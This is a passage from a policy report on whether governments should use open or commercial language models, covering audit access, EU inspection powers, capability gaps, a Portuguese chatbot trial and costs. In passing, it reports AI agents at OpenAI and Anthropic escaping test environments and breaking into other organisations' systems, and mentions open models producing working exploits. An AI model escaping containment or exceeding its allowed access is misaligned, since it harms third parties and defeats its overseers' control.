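Few public bodies could attempt this work. Amsterdam employs data scientists and had the weights of most of the models it compared, but it lacked the resources to run the large version of Apertus without compressing it. It published no study of any model's internal workings and tested the open models much as it tested the closed ones. For most institutions, the benefit of open weights is that a university or another specialist can examine the model without asking the vendor.

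Vendors could allow such studies without publishing their weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the vendor's servers or work in a secure room at its offices. They compare this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.

### Searching the training data

Only training data can show whether a model saw a particular text. With Apertus or Olmo, a researcher can search that data for a false claim about a politician, a copyrighted book or benchmark questions. If the benchmark questions are there, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, in widely used datasets. The training code lets outsiders check developers' claims about the data, such as the Swiss team's claim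 that it removed pages from websites that had refused AI crawlers.

A search of the training data cannot prove that a matching passage caused an answer, because the model may have learned the same claim from thousands of other pages. Nor can a failed search show that the model invented the claim, since the data may contain it in different words or another language. Somebody also has to rebuild and index the whole collection before searching it, which is a large job.

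Even when a model is fully published, outsiders may not be able to check everything that shaped it. A researcher who finds a slant in Apertus's answers to disputed questions can examine the ratings Qwen produced during Apertus's training, but cannot trace those ratings back to the data Qwen was trained on.

### Records of the deployed system

To investigate one decision, an auditor needs to know which version of the model the institution used, what instructions and documents the model received, what it answered and what the official did with the answer. None of this comes with the model, however open it is. Instructions alone can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered users of the social network X under altered instructions, which a researcher studying only Grok's weights would have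 missed. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

The institution largely decides which records exist and who sees them. A ministry that runs its own model can log everything or nothing, and it can refuse to share what it has. DINUM's gateway, for example, doesn't log conversations. The Dutch government, rather than a foreign vendor, was responsible for the secrecy around SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud, and a court ruled that the system violated the right to privacy because it was so opaque.

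Records cover only what happened to the people in them. To find out whether a claimant would have received different advice under another name, the auditor has to run the same version of the model again, so they need access to the model as well as the logs.

### Official powers to inspect commercial models

Vendors of closed models offer some substitutes for open access. They publish system cards, which describe a new model and the company's own tests of it, and they let government testers try some models before release. These tests can cover dangerous abilities that a ministry could not examine itself. But the company chooses what to publish and, under a voluntary arrangement, how much the testers may see.

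The European Commission can check a model without the vendor's agreement. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026). Its AI Office usually starts by demanding information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the others, because the office cannot judge a company's compliance without reliable information. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission), the office may evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if the office is investigating Europe-wide risks.

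The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, as well as any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluation, which addresses the worry that vendors watch their testers. It may appoint outside experts after checking their links with the company over at least the previous 12 months. These powers match most of what Casper and colleagues asked for.

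In October 2026 the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

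National institutions cannot use these powers themselves. A judge hearing an appeal over a refused benefit cannot order an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission can, but it would examine the model in general, not the ministry's use of it. The Commission also has to protect business secrets, so an inspection may satisfy it without giving a national parliament or court much new evidence.

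## How large is the capability gap, and for which public tasks does it matter?

The models that outsiders can examine most fully are usually not the most capable. How much quality a ministry would give up in return for control depends on which models it compares. The best open-weight models trail the best commercial models on sale, and fully open models such as Apertus and Olmo trail the best open-weight ones. Companies also have unreleased models, which may be ahead of everything on sale.

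### From commercial models to open weights

Researchers often measure this gap as the time since a commercial model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. A government that rules out Chinese models therefore faces a lag about twice as long.

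The figure was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. At its launch in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

Averaging over several months gives a steadier estimate of the gap. The research group Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier commercial ones for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months. Its rule was generous, counting an open model as caught up if it beat the older commercial model in at least 5% of resampled sets of scores. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

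The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In April, it had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

Published scores may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Averages can also hide a very poor result on a single test, as a developer of the Olmo models warns in the newsletter Interconnects. A ministry that needs a model for one job should therefore look at tests of that job.

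The best open-weight model may also be too large for a ministry to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning it has about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, storing them would take the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips. The main model on the French state's Albert API, gpt-oss-120b, is far smaller and dates from August 2025. Epoch gave it 141 points, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. This 17-point gap is about twice the average gap of eight points between the best open-weight and commercial models. Smaller models do catch up eventually. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less before.

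### From open weights to fully open models

Nobody seems to have published a current overall figure for the gap between the best open-weight models and fully open ones. Artificial Analysis scores both Apertus 70B and Olmo 3.1 32B at 89 out of 100 for openness, but that score does not measure capability.

The available evidence suggests that this gap is the larger one. Ibrahim reports that the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus model scored well below open-weight models of similar size on the Apertus team's own benchmarks, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. In Amsterdam's Dutch-language tests, it also scored lower on factual knowledge than an Alibaba model less than half its size.

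Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, the company that built Ticino's translation system, estimates that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared in September 2025. Epoch found that open-weight models were about three months behind on average up to October 2025. If both are right, Apertus was about 21 months behind the best open-weight models. But Magnolfi's figure is one practitioner's estimate, and the Swiss team has since released a better version.

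Fully open developers also release large models less often. Ai2's *Olmo 3* dates from late 2025, and the Olmicro models it has released since are small research models. By contrast, the timeline of important open-weight models in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) has at least four entries between February and August 2026. Lambert also points to Nvidia as a middle course, since it publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

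Computing power explains less of the gap than one might expect. Training Apertus 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of multiplying parameters by training tokens by six. Epoch estimates similar totals for two Chinese open-weight models, 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Much of the difference probably comes from the data, the model's design and the training after the first stage. Damiano Binaghi, who heads deep learning at Artificialy, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore both point to the data, because commercial developers can use licensed or undisclosed collections. If they are right, a new public laboratory with many more chips would still need better data that it could lawfully publish.

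### Models that companies have not released

Outsiders cannot measure how far a company's unreleased models are ahead of the ones it sells. Epoch and Raschka both warn that their figures exclude unreleased models, so the true lag of open models may be longer.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release in spring 2026, is a partial exception because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes some of the largest jumps since the institute began such tests in 2023 to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale that same month, so the withheld model may not have been far ahead of one that many customers could buy, though a single case is weak evidence about what companies withhold today.

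This gap makes no difference for most purchases, because a ministry cannot buy an unreleased model. It matters more to security agencies, which have to prepare for abilities they have not yet seen.

### The Portuguese experiment

General benchmarks are a poor guide to whether citizens would get worse answers if a government replaced a commercial chatbot with one it ran itself. Researchers at the University of Lisbon tested this directly by comparing the assistant on Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, with their own system (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*). They partnered with ARTE, the state agency responsible for the portal and its assistant.

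The gov.pt assistant opened in January 2025 and covers more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over the portal's pages. A large technology company, which the researchers do not name, provides the service.

The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from the portal and built a rival that runs on local machines. It answers a question in four steps:

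1. A search program finds up to ten page or section titles that match the question.
2. The language model compares the question with these titles and decides whether it concerns public services. If not, the user gets a request to rephrase it.
3. The search program scores every paragraph, half on shared words and half on similarity of meaning, and adds up the scores for each page. It selects up to three pages.
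4. The model writes an answer from those pages.

The main model was Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B further trained on Portuguese. The researchers compressed it to four bits per parameter so it would run in about 48 gigabytes of memory.

The test used 125 passages from the portal, with a plain question written for each. Another 12 questions were on unrelated subjects, such as football, and nine sounded relevant but had no answer on the site, such as how to claim back the cost of a Tarot reading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced a wordier version of each question, bringing the total to 292, and these versions were corrected by hand. Llama 3.3 70B compared each answer with the reference answer and rated how similar they were in meaning, from 0 to 5.

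| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B alone | 2.56 | 2.48 |

The local system did slightly better on direct questions and slightly worse on wordy ones. Across both sets, the two systems were effectively tied, at 0.04 points apart.

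The researchers also asked 61 questions that a public service should decline, such as a request to diagnose depression. The gov.pt assistant declined all of them and the local system declined 60. But the local system also wrongly rejected about 6% of the legitimate questions as off-topic, so some citizens with an ordinary question would have got no help.

Speed was a bigger problem. The researchers ran two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model on a server with ten Nvidia L40 chips. Each simulated user requested 100 tokens, about a short paragraph. With 100 users at once, the median wait was 23 seconds and 95% of answers arrived within 30 seconds. With 500 users, these figures rose to 60 and 89 seconds. A single copy spread over all ten chips could not reliably serve 500 users. The 8-billion-parameter model returned 95% of its answers within 15 seconds with 500 users, but they were much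 worse.

Few people would wait a minute and a half for a paragraph. The researchers point out that more chips would shorten the wait. Five hundred simultaneous requests would also be very heavy traffic for a country of Portugal's size. The researchers did not report how quickly the gov.pt assistant answered.

### How far the Portuguese result goes

Branco and colleagues conclude that small models can provide "an identical level of service" for well-defined administrative tasks. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, partly because of how they marked the answers. They used a model as the judge, and Gervásio 70B is an adapted copy of that model, so its phrasing may have earned higher marks. The judge also measured similarity to a reference answer, not whether a citizen could act on the advice, so an answer with one wrong deadline might still get a high mark. They do not report checking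 the marks against human graders' marks.

The researchers were also testing their own system, with questions they had written from the pages they had indexed. They tried several models and could compare the best one with gov.pt's single entry.

The comparison with the gov.pt assistant is also dated. The assistant had no API, so the researchers typed in the questions by hand on October 2, 2025. They did not know which model it used, and it may have been a small, cheap one. The experiment therefore compares two services and does not show how an open-weight model compares with the best commercial models.

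Even so, this evidence is useful for a government in Portugal's position because it suggests that, on this task, a self-hosted model could have replaced the assistant the state was using without a large loss of quality. For a stronger test, researchers could give a current commercial model and a self-hosted one the same retrieved pages and ask officials to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

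The result also does not transfer directly to fully open models. Gervásio 70B is built on Llama, which is only open-weight.

### What retrieval and local language data add

The Portuguese scores help explain how a model well behind the frontier can perform comparably on this kind of task. Retrieval raised Gervásio 70B's score by 0.61 points on direct questions and 0.42 on wordy ones. A commercial model trained on more facts loses much of its advantage when it and a weaker model both work from the same official page.

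But retrieval does not make up for a weak model. It added only 0.28 and 0.22 points to Gervásio 8B, which still scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B did with no documents. The model has to be good enough to pick out the relevant rule and apply it to the question.

Training on local text helped less in Portuguese. Gervásio 70B, without retrieval, scored 0.24 points higher than the original Llama on direct questions and 0.10 higher on wordy ones. The benefit may be larger in languages with less text online. Lu and colleagues write that many global models cover Burmese, Lao and Khmer poorly, and that Malaysia's ILMU model outperforms global models on tests in Malay. Ibrahim cites estimates that about 10% of current models' training data is not in English, compared with 40% for Apertus. A government working in a poorly served language may therefore lose little by using a local model, and may gain.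 It would have to keep comparing local and commercial models, since commercial developers can add languages too.

### Tests of Apertus

Apertus has done less well than Gervásio on a similar task. The Zurich agency Liip tried it in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for residents. Josef Kruckenberg, who heads Liip's generative AI projects, told Ibrahim that version 1.5 gives more useful answers than its predecessor, follows instructions better and is more likely to decline to answer when it lacks information. It still lags on the criterion Liip considers most important, faithfulness, which is the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer.

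That is a serious weakness for a public information service, because a citizen may never apply for a benefit they were entitled to if a model adds an invented condition to a real rule. Better search cannot fix this, because the model makes the error after it has received the right page. The Portuguese judge could easily have missed such errors, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Mistakes in Liip's tests could come from the search program as well as the model. One answer about Zurich's population was inaccurate partly because the search program had not selected the latest source.

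Artificialy is more positive about translation. Binaghi says the company often prefers Apertus to other models for this work, especially when a text involves Switzerland's four national languages or sensitive documents. His company sells systems built on Apertus, so he has an interest in praising it, which makes his criticism more credible. He says Apertus has improved considerably at multi-step tasks but is not yet as good as other open-weight models. These judgements indicate where Apertus is weak, but Ibrahim reports no scores that would show how large the gap is.

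### Which public tasks need the strongest model?

A lag of several months matters little if the weaker model already does the job well. It matters more when a task is near the limit of what any model can do, or when an opponent may be using a better model. The ratings below are estimates, and the quality of the evidence behind them varies widely.

| Task | Likely cost of using a weaker model | Can staff catch the errors? |
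|---|---|---|
| Translation | Small in well-supported languages | Usually, if they know both languages |
| Information for citizens | Small with good retrieval | Rarely, once the answer has gone out |
| Coding | Moderate | Often, by running tests |
| Legal analysis | Unknown, probably large in hard cases | Only by redoing much of the work |
| Multi-step agents | Small for short tasks, large for long ones | Only with checks along the way |
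| Cyber defence | Large | Sometimes only after an attack |

The case for a public model is strongest in translation. In Ticino, the migration office benefits most from the Apertus system because the office handles personal documents in many languages. Keeping those files inside the canton probably matters more to the office than slightly smoother translations.

Agencies can also use a self-hosted model for information services, provided they test it for unsupported statements and for questions it wrongly refuses to answer, since a model can have a good average score and still do both. The agency could have the chatbot quote the official page beside each answer so that citizens can check it.

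The choice between open models matters a great deal for coding. Programming is one of Apertus's weakest areas, while Franzen reports particularly large improvements for Kimi K3.1 Pro in work that involves repeated coding and debugging. A programmer can run the code and reject what fails, though a security flaw may pass ordinary tests. Many programming jobs also involve no citizens' data, so sending them to a commercial service is easier to justify.

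No study appears to have measured the gap for legal analysis in government. Lu and colleagues write that reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer, are significantly better at complex tasks such as legal interpretation. They also warn that general-purpose models often lack the precision the work requires. Retrieval can supply the statute and the leading cases, but the model must still work out which exception applies to the facts. The gap is therefore probably wider for legal analysis than for simple questions about services. A court or ministry could measure it by giving several models its own closed cases and having lawyers mark each analysis without knowing which model wrote it.

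Small differences in reliability compound when a model works as an agent. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A model that is 99% reliable per step would finish a 30-step task 74% of the time, while one that is 97% reliable would finish it 40% of the time.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag commercial ones by about 4.4 months as agents. The estimate uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In September commercial models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and Mozilla considered either kind sufficient for tasks of under eight hours. But the measure counts a model as able to handle tasks of a given length if it succeeds half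 the time. No benefits office could accept that failure rate, so the safe limit for a public service is much shorter. A self-hosted model may do well at booking an appointment, which takes only a few steps. For longer work, Lu and colleagues suggest having a person approve the agent's actions, which also limits the damage if an attacker manipulates the agent.

Cyber defence is the public task that most clearly needs the strongest model, and it is also where the capability gap is best measured. In July AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind commercial models on narrow tasks, such as finding a single flaw, and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's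 next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October.

The newest official test is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks, Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, five months before Kimi's weights came out. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while freely available models have become more capable.

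A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in results. The earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when Moonshot published its weights in July. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

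Attackers can download open-weight models too. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A security agency with access to the best commercial models has a few months to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers can download something comparable. AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time.

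An open-weight model is still useful for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A government security team could reasonably pay for the strongest commercial model it can get and keep an open-weight one installed in case it loses access to the commercial model during an attack.

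## What does each choice cost?

Somebody has to pay to train a language model, run it, and connect it to an office's work, which takes staff and software. A commercial supplier charges for training and running the model in a single price per token. A government that downloads a model pays for everything except the training, which the developer pays for.

### Training a model

Developers who publish a training cost usually calculate it from chip time. In a table of published models compiled by Lu and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 took about 1.376 million GPU-hours to train and cost about $2.75 million, or $2 per GPU-hour. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours and cost $5.576 million, also $2 per GPU-hour. Both costs appear to be chip time multiplied by a typical rental price.

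The Swiss team reported no dollar cost for Apertus. At $2 an hour, its roughly 6 million GPU-hours would cost about $12 million. The rate is only illustrative, because it is for a different chip and the team used a public supercomputer that it did not rent by the hour.

The $12 million covers only the final run. Before that, a team trains smaller models to compare designs and data mixes, and some of those attempts fail. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. For Apertus, that gives:

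- low estimate: $12 million × 1.2 = $14.4 million
- high estimate: $12 million × 4 = $48 million

The Swiss supercomputing centre provided more than 10 million GPU-hours, about 1.7 times as many as the final run used. Those hours would be worth about $20 million, near the lower end of the range.

Adapting an existing model takes far less chip time, as the same rate shows for four projects.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
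|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, from scratch | About 6,000,000 | $12 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, from scratch | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |
| SEA-LION v3 70B, retrained from Llama | 76,160 | $152,000 |
| Amália 9B, instruction training only | About 5,600 | $11,000 |

None of these figures includes staff or data. Amália's initial budget was €5.5 million, so salaries and data probably cost much more than the chips. Data has become more expensive. The Singapore team told Lu and colleagues that copyright lawsuits had raised the prices owners expect. The team also said it had to collect some material through field interviews because nobody had put it online.

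Lu and colleagues add that good software for coordinating the chips can double the efficiency of a run, so a team without it might pay twice as much for the same model. They suggest roughly estimating the budget from the market value of companies that have built comparable models. That value is a poor guide for a ministry because it also reflects a company's customers and the profits that investors expect.

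### A year of use by 50,000 officials

Suppose a government has 50,000 officials who each use 20,000 tokens on 220 working days:

50,000 × 20,000 × 220 = 220 billion tokens a year

Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 English words by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, including everything the model reads. That is heavy use compared with the French trial, where users sent about two messages per licence a week. But one long PDF can take 125,000 tokens, so a few officials who upload large files could use as many tokens as dozens of their colleagues.

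Suppliers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. If 80% of the tokens are input, the average price is:

price per million tokens = 0.8 × input price + 0.2 × output price

The table applies this to list prices from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of the company's most capable model on general sale, and the other prices come from the general price lists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

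| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Bill for 220 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.96 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3.17 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.58 million |
| GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $792,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $396,000 |
| Mistral Large | $0.50 / $1.50 | $154,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $39,600 |

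The most expensive model costs a hundred times as much as the cheapest, so an agency can save more by sending simple tasks to a small model than by negotiating a discount. Even the highest bill is only $79 per official a year.

OpenAI charges 10% more for servers that meet the US government's FedRAMP security standard, and doubles the input price of its GPT-6 models for very long requests. Anthropic adds 10% to keep processing inside the United States. Anthropic and Mistral halve the price of requests that don't need an immediate response, and charge much less for text the model has recently processed.

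### When is self-hosting cheaper?

Self-hosting costs roughly the same whether staff use the model or not. It is therefore cheaper than an API when:

price per token × number of tokens > fixed yearly cost

The fixed cost depends mainly on how many chips the service needs. French state inspectors give a real example. Cunéo and colleagues describe an arrangement with Mistral that provides eight chips for the equivalent of 10,000 active users. At that ratio, 50,000 daily users would need 40 chips. An illustrative budget might be:

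| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 40 chips, rented all year at $2 an hour | $701,000 |
| 30% extra for a certified secure cloud | $210,000 |
| Ten staff at $120,000 each | $1.2 million |
| Total | About $2.1 million |

The 30% is the midpoint of the 20% to 40% that Cunéo and colleagues say SecNumCloud-certified hosting often adds. The salaries are an assumption. The number of chips is also uncertain, because the French users may have made far lighter demands. A ministry has to size its system for the busiest hour, and in the Portuguese experiment people waited a minute when 500 of them sent requests to the ten-chip server at once.

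On these figures, self-hosting costs less than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 and more than every other model in the table. Its advantage over those two is small enough for a discount to reverse. The discounts that US agencies now get, 50% from OpenAI and 40% from Anthropic, would cut the two bills to about $2.0 million and $1.9 million.

But the ministry would run an open-weight model on its 40 chips, not Astra or Fable, and other companies sell access to open-weight models very cheaply. Mistral Large would cost $154,000 through Mistral's API, about a fourteenth of the self-hosting budget. The difference of nearly $2 million a year, or $39 per official, is roughly what this ministry would pay to keep its requests on machines it controls and to decide when to change models. That may be a reasonable price for a tax or migration office, but the ministry should not present self-hosting as a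 saving.

More traffic might not close the gap. The rule treats the yearly cost as fixed, but 40 chips have limited capacity, and a ministry whose office-hours traffic doubles has to rent more. In this example, the chips alone cost about $4.10 per million tokens, compared with an average of $0.70 for Mistral Large. Mistral can charge less partly because it keeps its chips busy with customers who work at different times.

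### Idle chips

Officials who work eight hours a day, 220 days a year, work 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, so chips that serve only them are idle 80% of the time. The full cost of self-hosting is then $9.60 per million tokens. If the ministry could keep the chips as busy at all other times as they are in office hours, for example by transcribing recordings or indexing archives, the cost would fall to $1.93. Night work can wait, so its cost should be compared with a supplier's half-price rate for work that isn't urgent.

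Low uptake is a bigger risk. Cunéo and colleagues report that only about 10% of staff with access to the French service were active users. If only a tenth of the 50,000 officials used the model, the Opus 5.5 bill would drop to $158,000, but a ministry committed to 40 chips would still pay $2.1 million. The ministry could reduce this risk by starting with eight chips and adding more as demand grew.

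Sharing also lowers costs, because one team can look after a larger system. If four ministries of this size used the same ten staff, the cost would fall from $9.60 to about $5.50 per million tokens. Albert API has this advantage over separate ministry systems.

### Long agent tasks

Agents use many more tokens than chatbots. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000 in a one-hour programming session. That is more than three days' allowance for an official in the scenario above. At Opus 5.5 prices, the session costs $0.58, including $0.08 for running time. If all 50,000 officials ran one such session every working day instead of using the chatbot, the yearly bill would be $6.4 million.

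A self-hosted system would need about 130 chips for the same number of tokens and cost about $4.2 million, so self-hosting can be cheaper than a strong commercial model when agents are used heavily. That holds only if the open-weight model completes the tasks as often. At the success rates in the earlier 30-step example, 74% and 40%, the better model needs an average of 1.35 attempts per finished task and the weaker one needs 2.5. The weaker model would have to cost 46% less per attempt to break even, not counting the time staff spend finding its failures.

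Bills also rise faster than the length of the task. An agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step, so if every step adds 2,000 tokens, *n* steps require this much input:

input tokens = 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2

An agent reads 2.55 million tokens over a 50-step task and 10.1 million over a 100-step task, almost four times as many. At the ordinary Opus 5.5 price, the input for the longer task would cost $40.40. Caching, in which the supplier stores text that the model has already processed, would reduce this to about $3 if each step followed within five minutes of the last. An agent that has to wait for an official's approval may lose that discount, unless the agency pays more for an hour of storage. Agencies that want human checks should therefore include them in their cost tests.

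### What France has spent

Real spending is harder to compare than list prices, because governments rarely publish the number of users or tokens behind a total. France has published more than most. Cunéo and colleagues give these figures for 2023 to 2025:

| Body | AI spending |
|---|---|
| DINUM | €8.7 million |
| Ministries, excluding the defence AI agency | €26.2 million |
| France Travail, the public employment service | €18.7 million |

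Together they spent €53.6 million, or about €18 million a year. The period covered is not exact, because DINUM's total includes €1.2 million for 2026, according to a footnote. DINUM's share was small even for an organisation of its size. It has 250 staff and a budget of about €55 million, according to a hearing record from the Assemblée nationale.

The state planned to spend much more on AI in the wider economy. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes (Court of Auditors), puts planned spending on the national AI strategy for the same three years at €1.1 billion, mainly to spread AI through business. By June 2025 the state had used only 35% of that money. The auditors found progress in public administration "very disappointing" and noted that this area had not been a priority.

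In June 2026 the government announced another €655 million. L'Informaticien's *L'État va investir 655 M€ dans l'IA pour la fonction publique* describes it as money for state employees' tools, including the Assistant, a transcription service and a translator for 64 languages. But The Next Web reports that the plan also pays for computing capacity, research and support for businesses, so it would be wrong to conclude that spending on administration rose twelvefold.

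The Assistant itself appears cheap. Cunéo and colleagues put the cost of the Mistral arrangement at about €300,000 a year, or €30 per active user. They list this under licence subscriptions, so it may leave out some hosting and staff costs. They estimate that extending the arrangement to between one and two million people would cost around €3 million a year, before any renegotiation. At €30 per active user, that total fits one million people if 10% of them remain active. If half of them used it, the same rate would come to €15 million.

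A few other contract values are public. The agreement between DINUM and the finance ministry, published by the Ministère de l'économie, capped the ministry's contribution to the trial at €129,849.19. Press reports that Lu and colleagues cite put an Australian agreement with OpenAI at $50,000 and the US Department of Defense's at $200 million. Another government cannot use a total to compare prices without knowing the number of users or the volume of work.

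France Travail has the longest record of costs and benefits. Cunéo and colleagues report that the Court of Auditors estimated the agency would spend €108 million on developing AI tools between 2017 and 2025 and gain almost €120 million in gross benefits. The surplus of about €12 million over nine years could disappear if the auditors overvalued the time staff saved. The €108 million averages €12 million a year, about twice the rate implied by the €18.7 million for 2023 to 2025, so the two totals probably cover different things.

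### Costs that comparisons leave out

Staff are the easiest cost to overlook, because an agency may already employ them. France Travail has 60 full-time posts in its AI team. If each costs €80,000 a year, the team would cost €4.8 million, sixteen times the yearly price of the Mistral arrangement. Hiring is also difficult. Cunéo and colleagues found that companies pay some experienced specialists 40% to 60% more than the state does.

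Agencies that buy a model also need people for security reviews, legal checks, data preparation and training. MAREVA 2, the French state's method for judging digital projects, leaves out the cost of supporting a new tool after launch. Cunéo and colleagues want DINUM to revise the method, and say AI usually costs more than forecast.

The total should also include failed trials. The inspectors cite estimates that 70% to 95% of AI trials never become working services. If four out of five fail and all cost the same, an organisation pays for five trials to get one working service. The inspectors note that many of these trials are cheap and that organisations start them without much selection, so the average failure may cost much less than the average success.

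Institutions pay migration costs each time they change models. Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3.5 on April 28, 2026, and deprecated it on October 31, advising customers to use Mistral Large 4 for new work (*Mistral Medium 3.5*, 2026). Suppose the French state's 140 or so AI products each had 1,000 test answers, and each answer took five minutes to check. Checking them all for two model changes a year would take about 23,000 hours, or about $930,000 of work at $40 an hour.

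Differences in quality can outweigh all other costs. If a weaker model takes each of the 50,000 officials one extra minute a day, they lose 183,000 hours a year. At $40 an hour that is $7.3 million, more than any chatbot bill in the table of prices. The weaker model can still save time overall if it runs inside the ministry's network and officials don't have to remove names before they use it. DITP's trial did not measure this difference.

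An agency that commits to three years of hardware, whether by buying chips or signing a lease, gives up the benefit of later price cuts by commercial vendors. Anthropic, for example, cut its price by 20% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The agency can still run better open models on the same chips as they appear.

Most budgets also omit environmental effects. Lu and colleagues cite Mistral's estimate that a 400-token answer from an older model, Mistral Large 2, produced 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and used 45 millilitres of water. At that rate, the 44 billion output tokens in the example would produce about 125 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and use about 5 million litres of water a year. Buying through an API moves these effects to the supplier's site but does not remove them.

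Training a national model is very hard to justify on cost alone. If the 50,000 officials were the only users of Apertus for three years, its development would add $22 to $73 to the cost of every million tokens, more than the full price of GPT-6 Astra. The expense is easier to justify when other agencies, companies and researchers use the model too, as the Swiss team intended.

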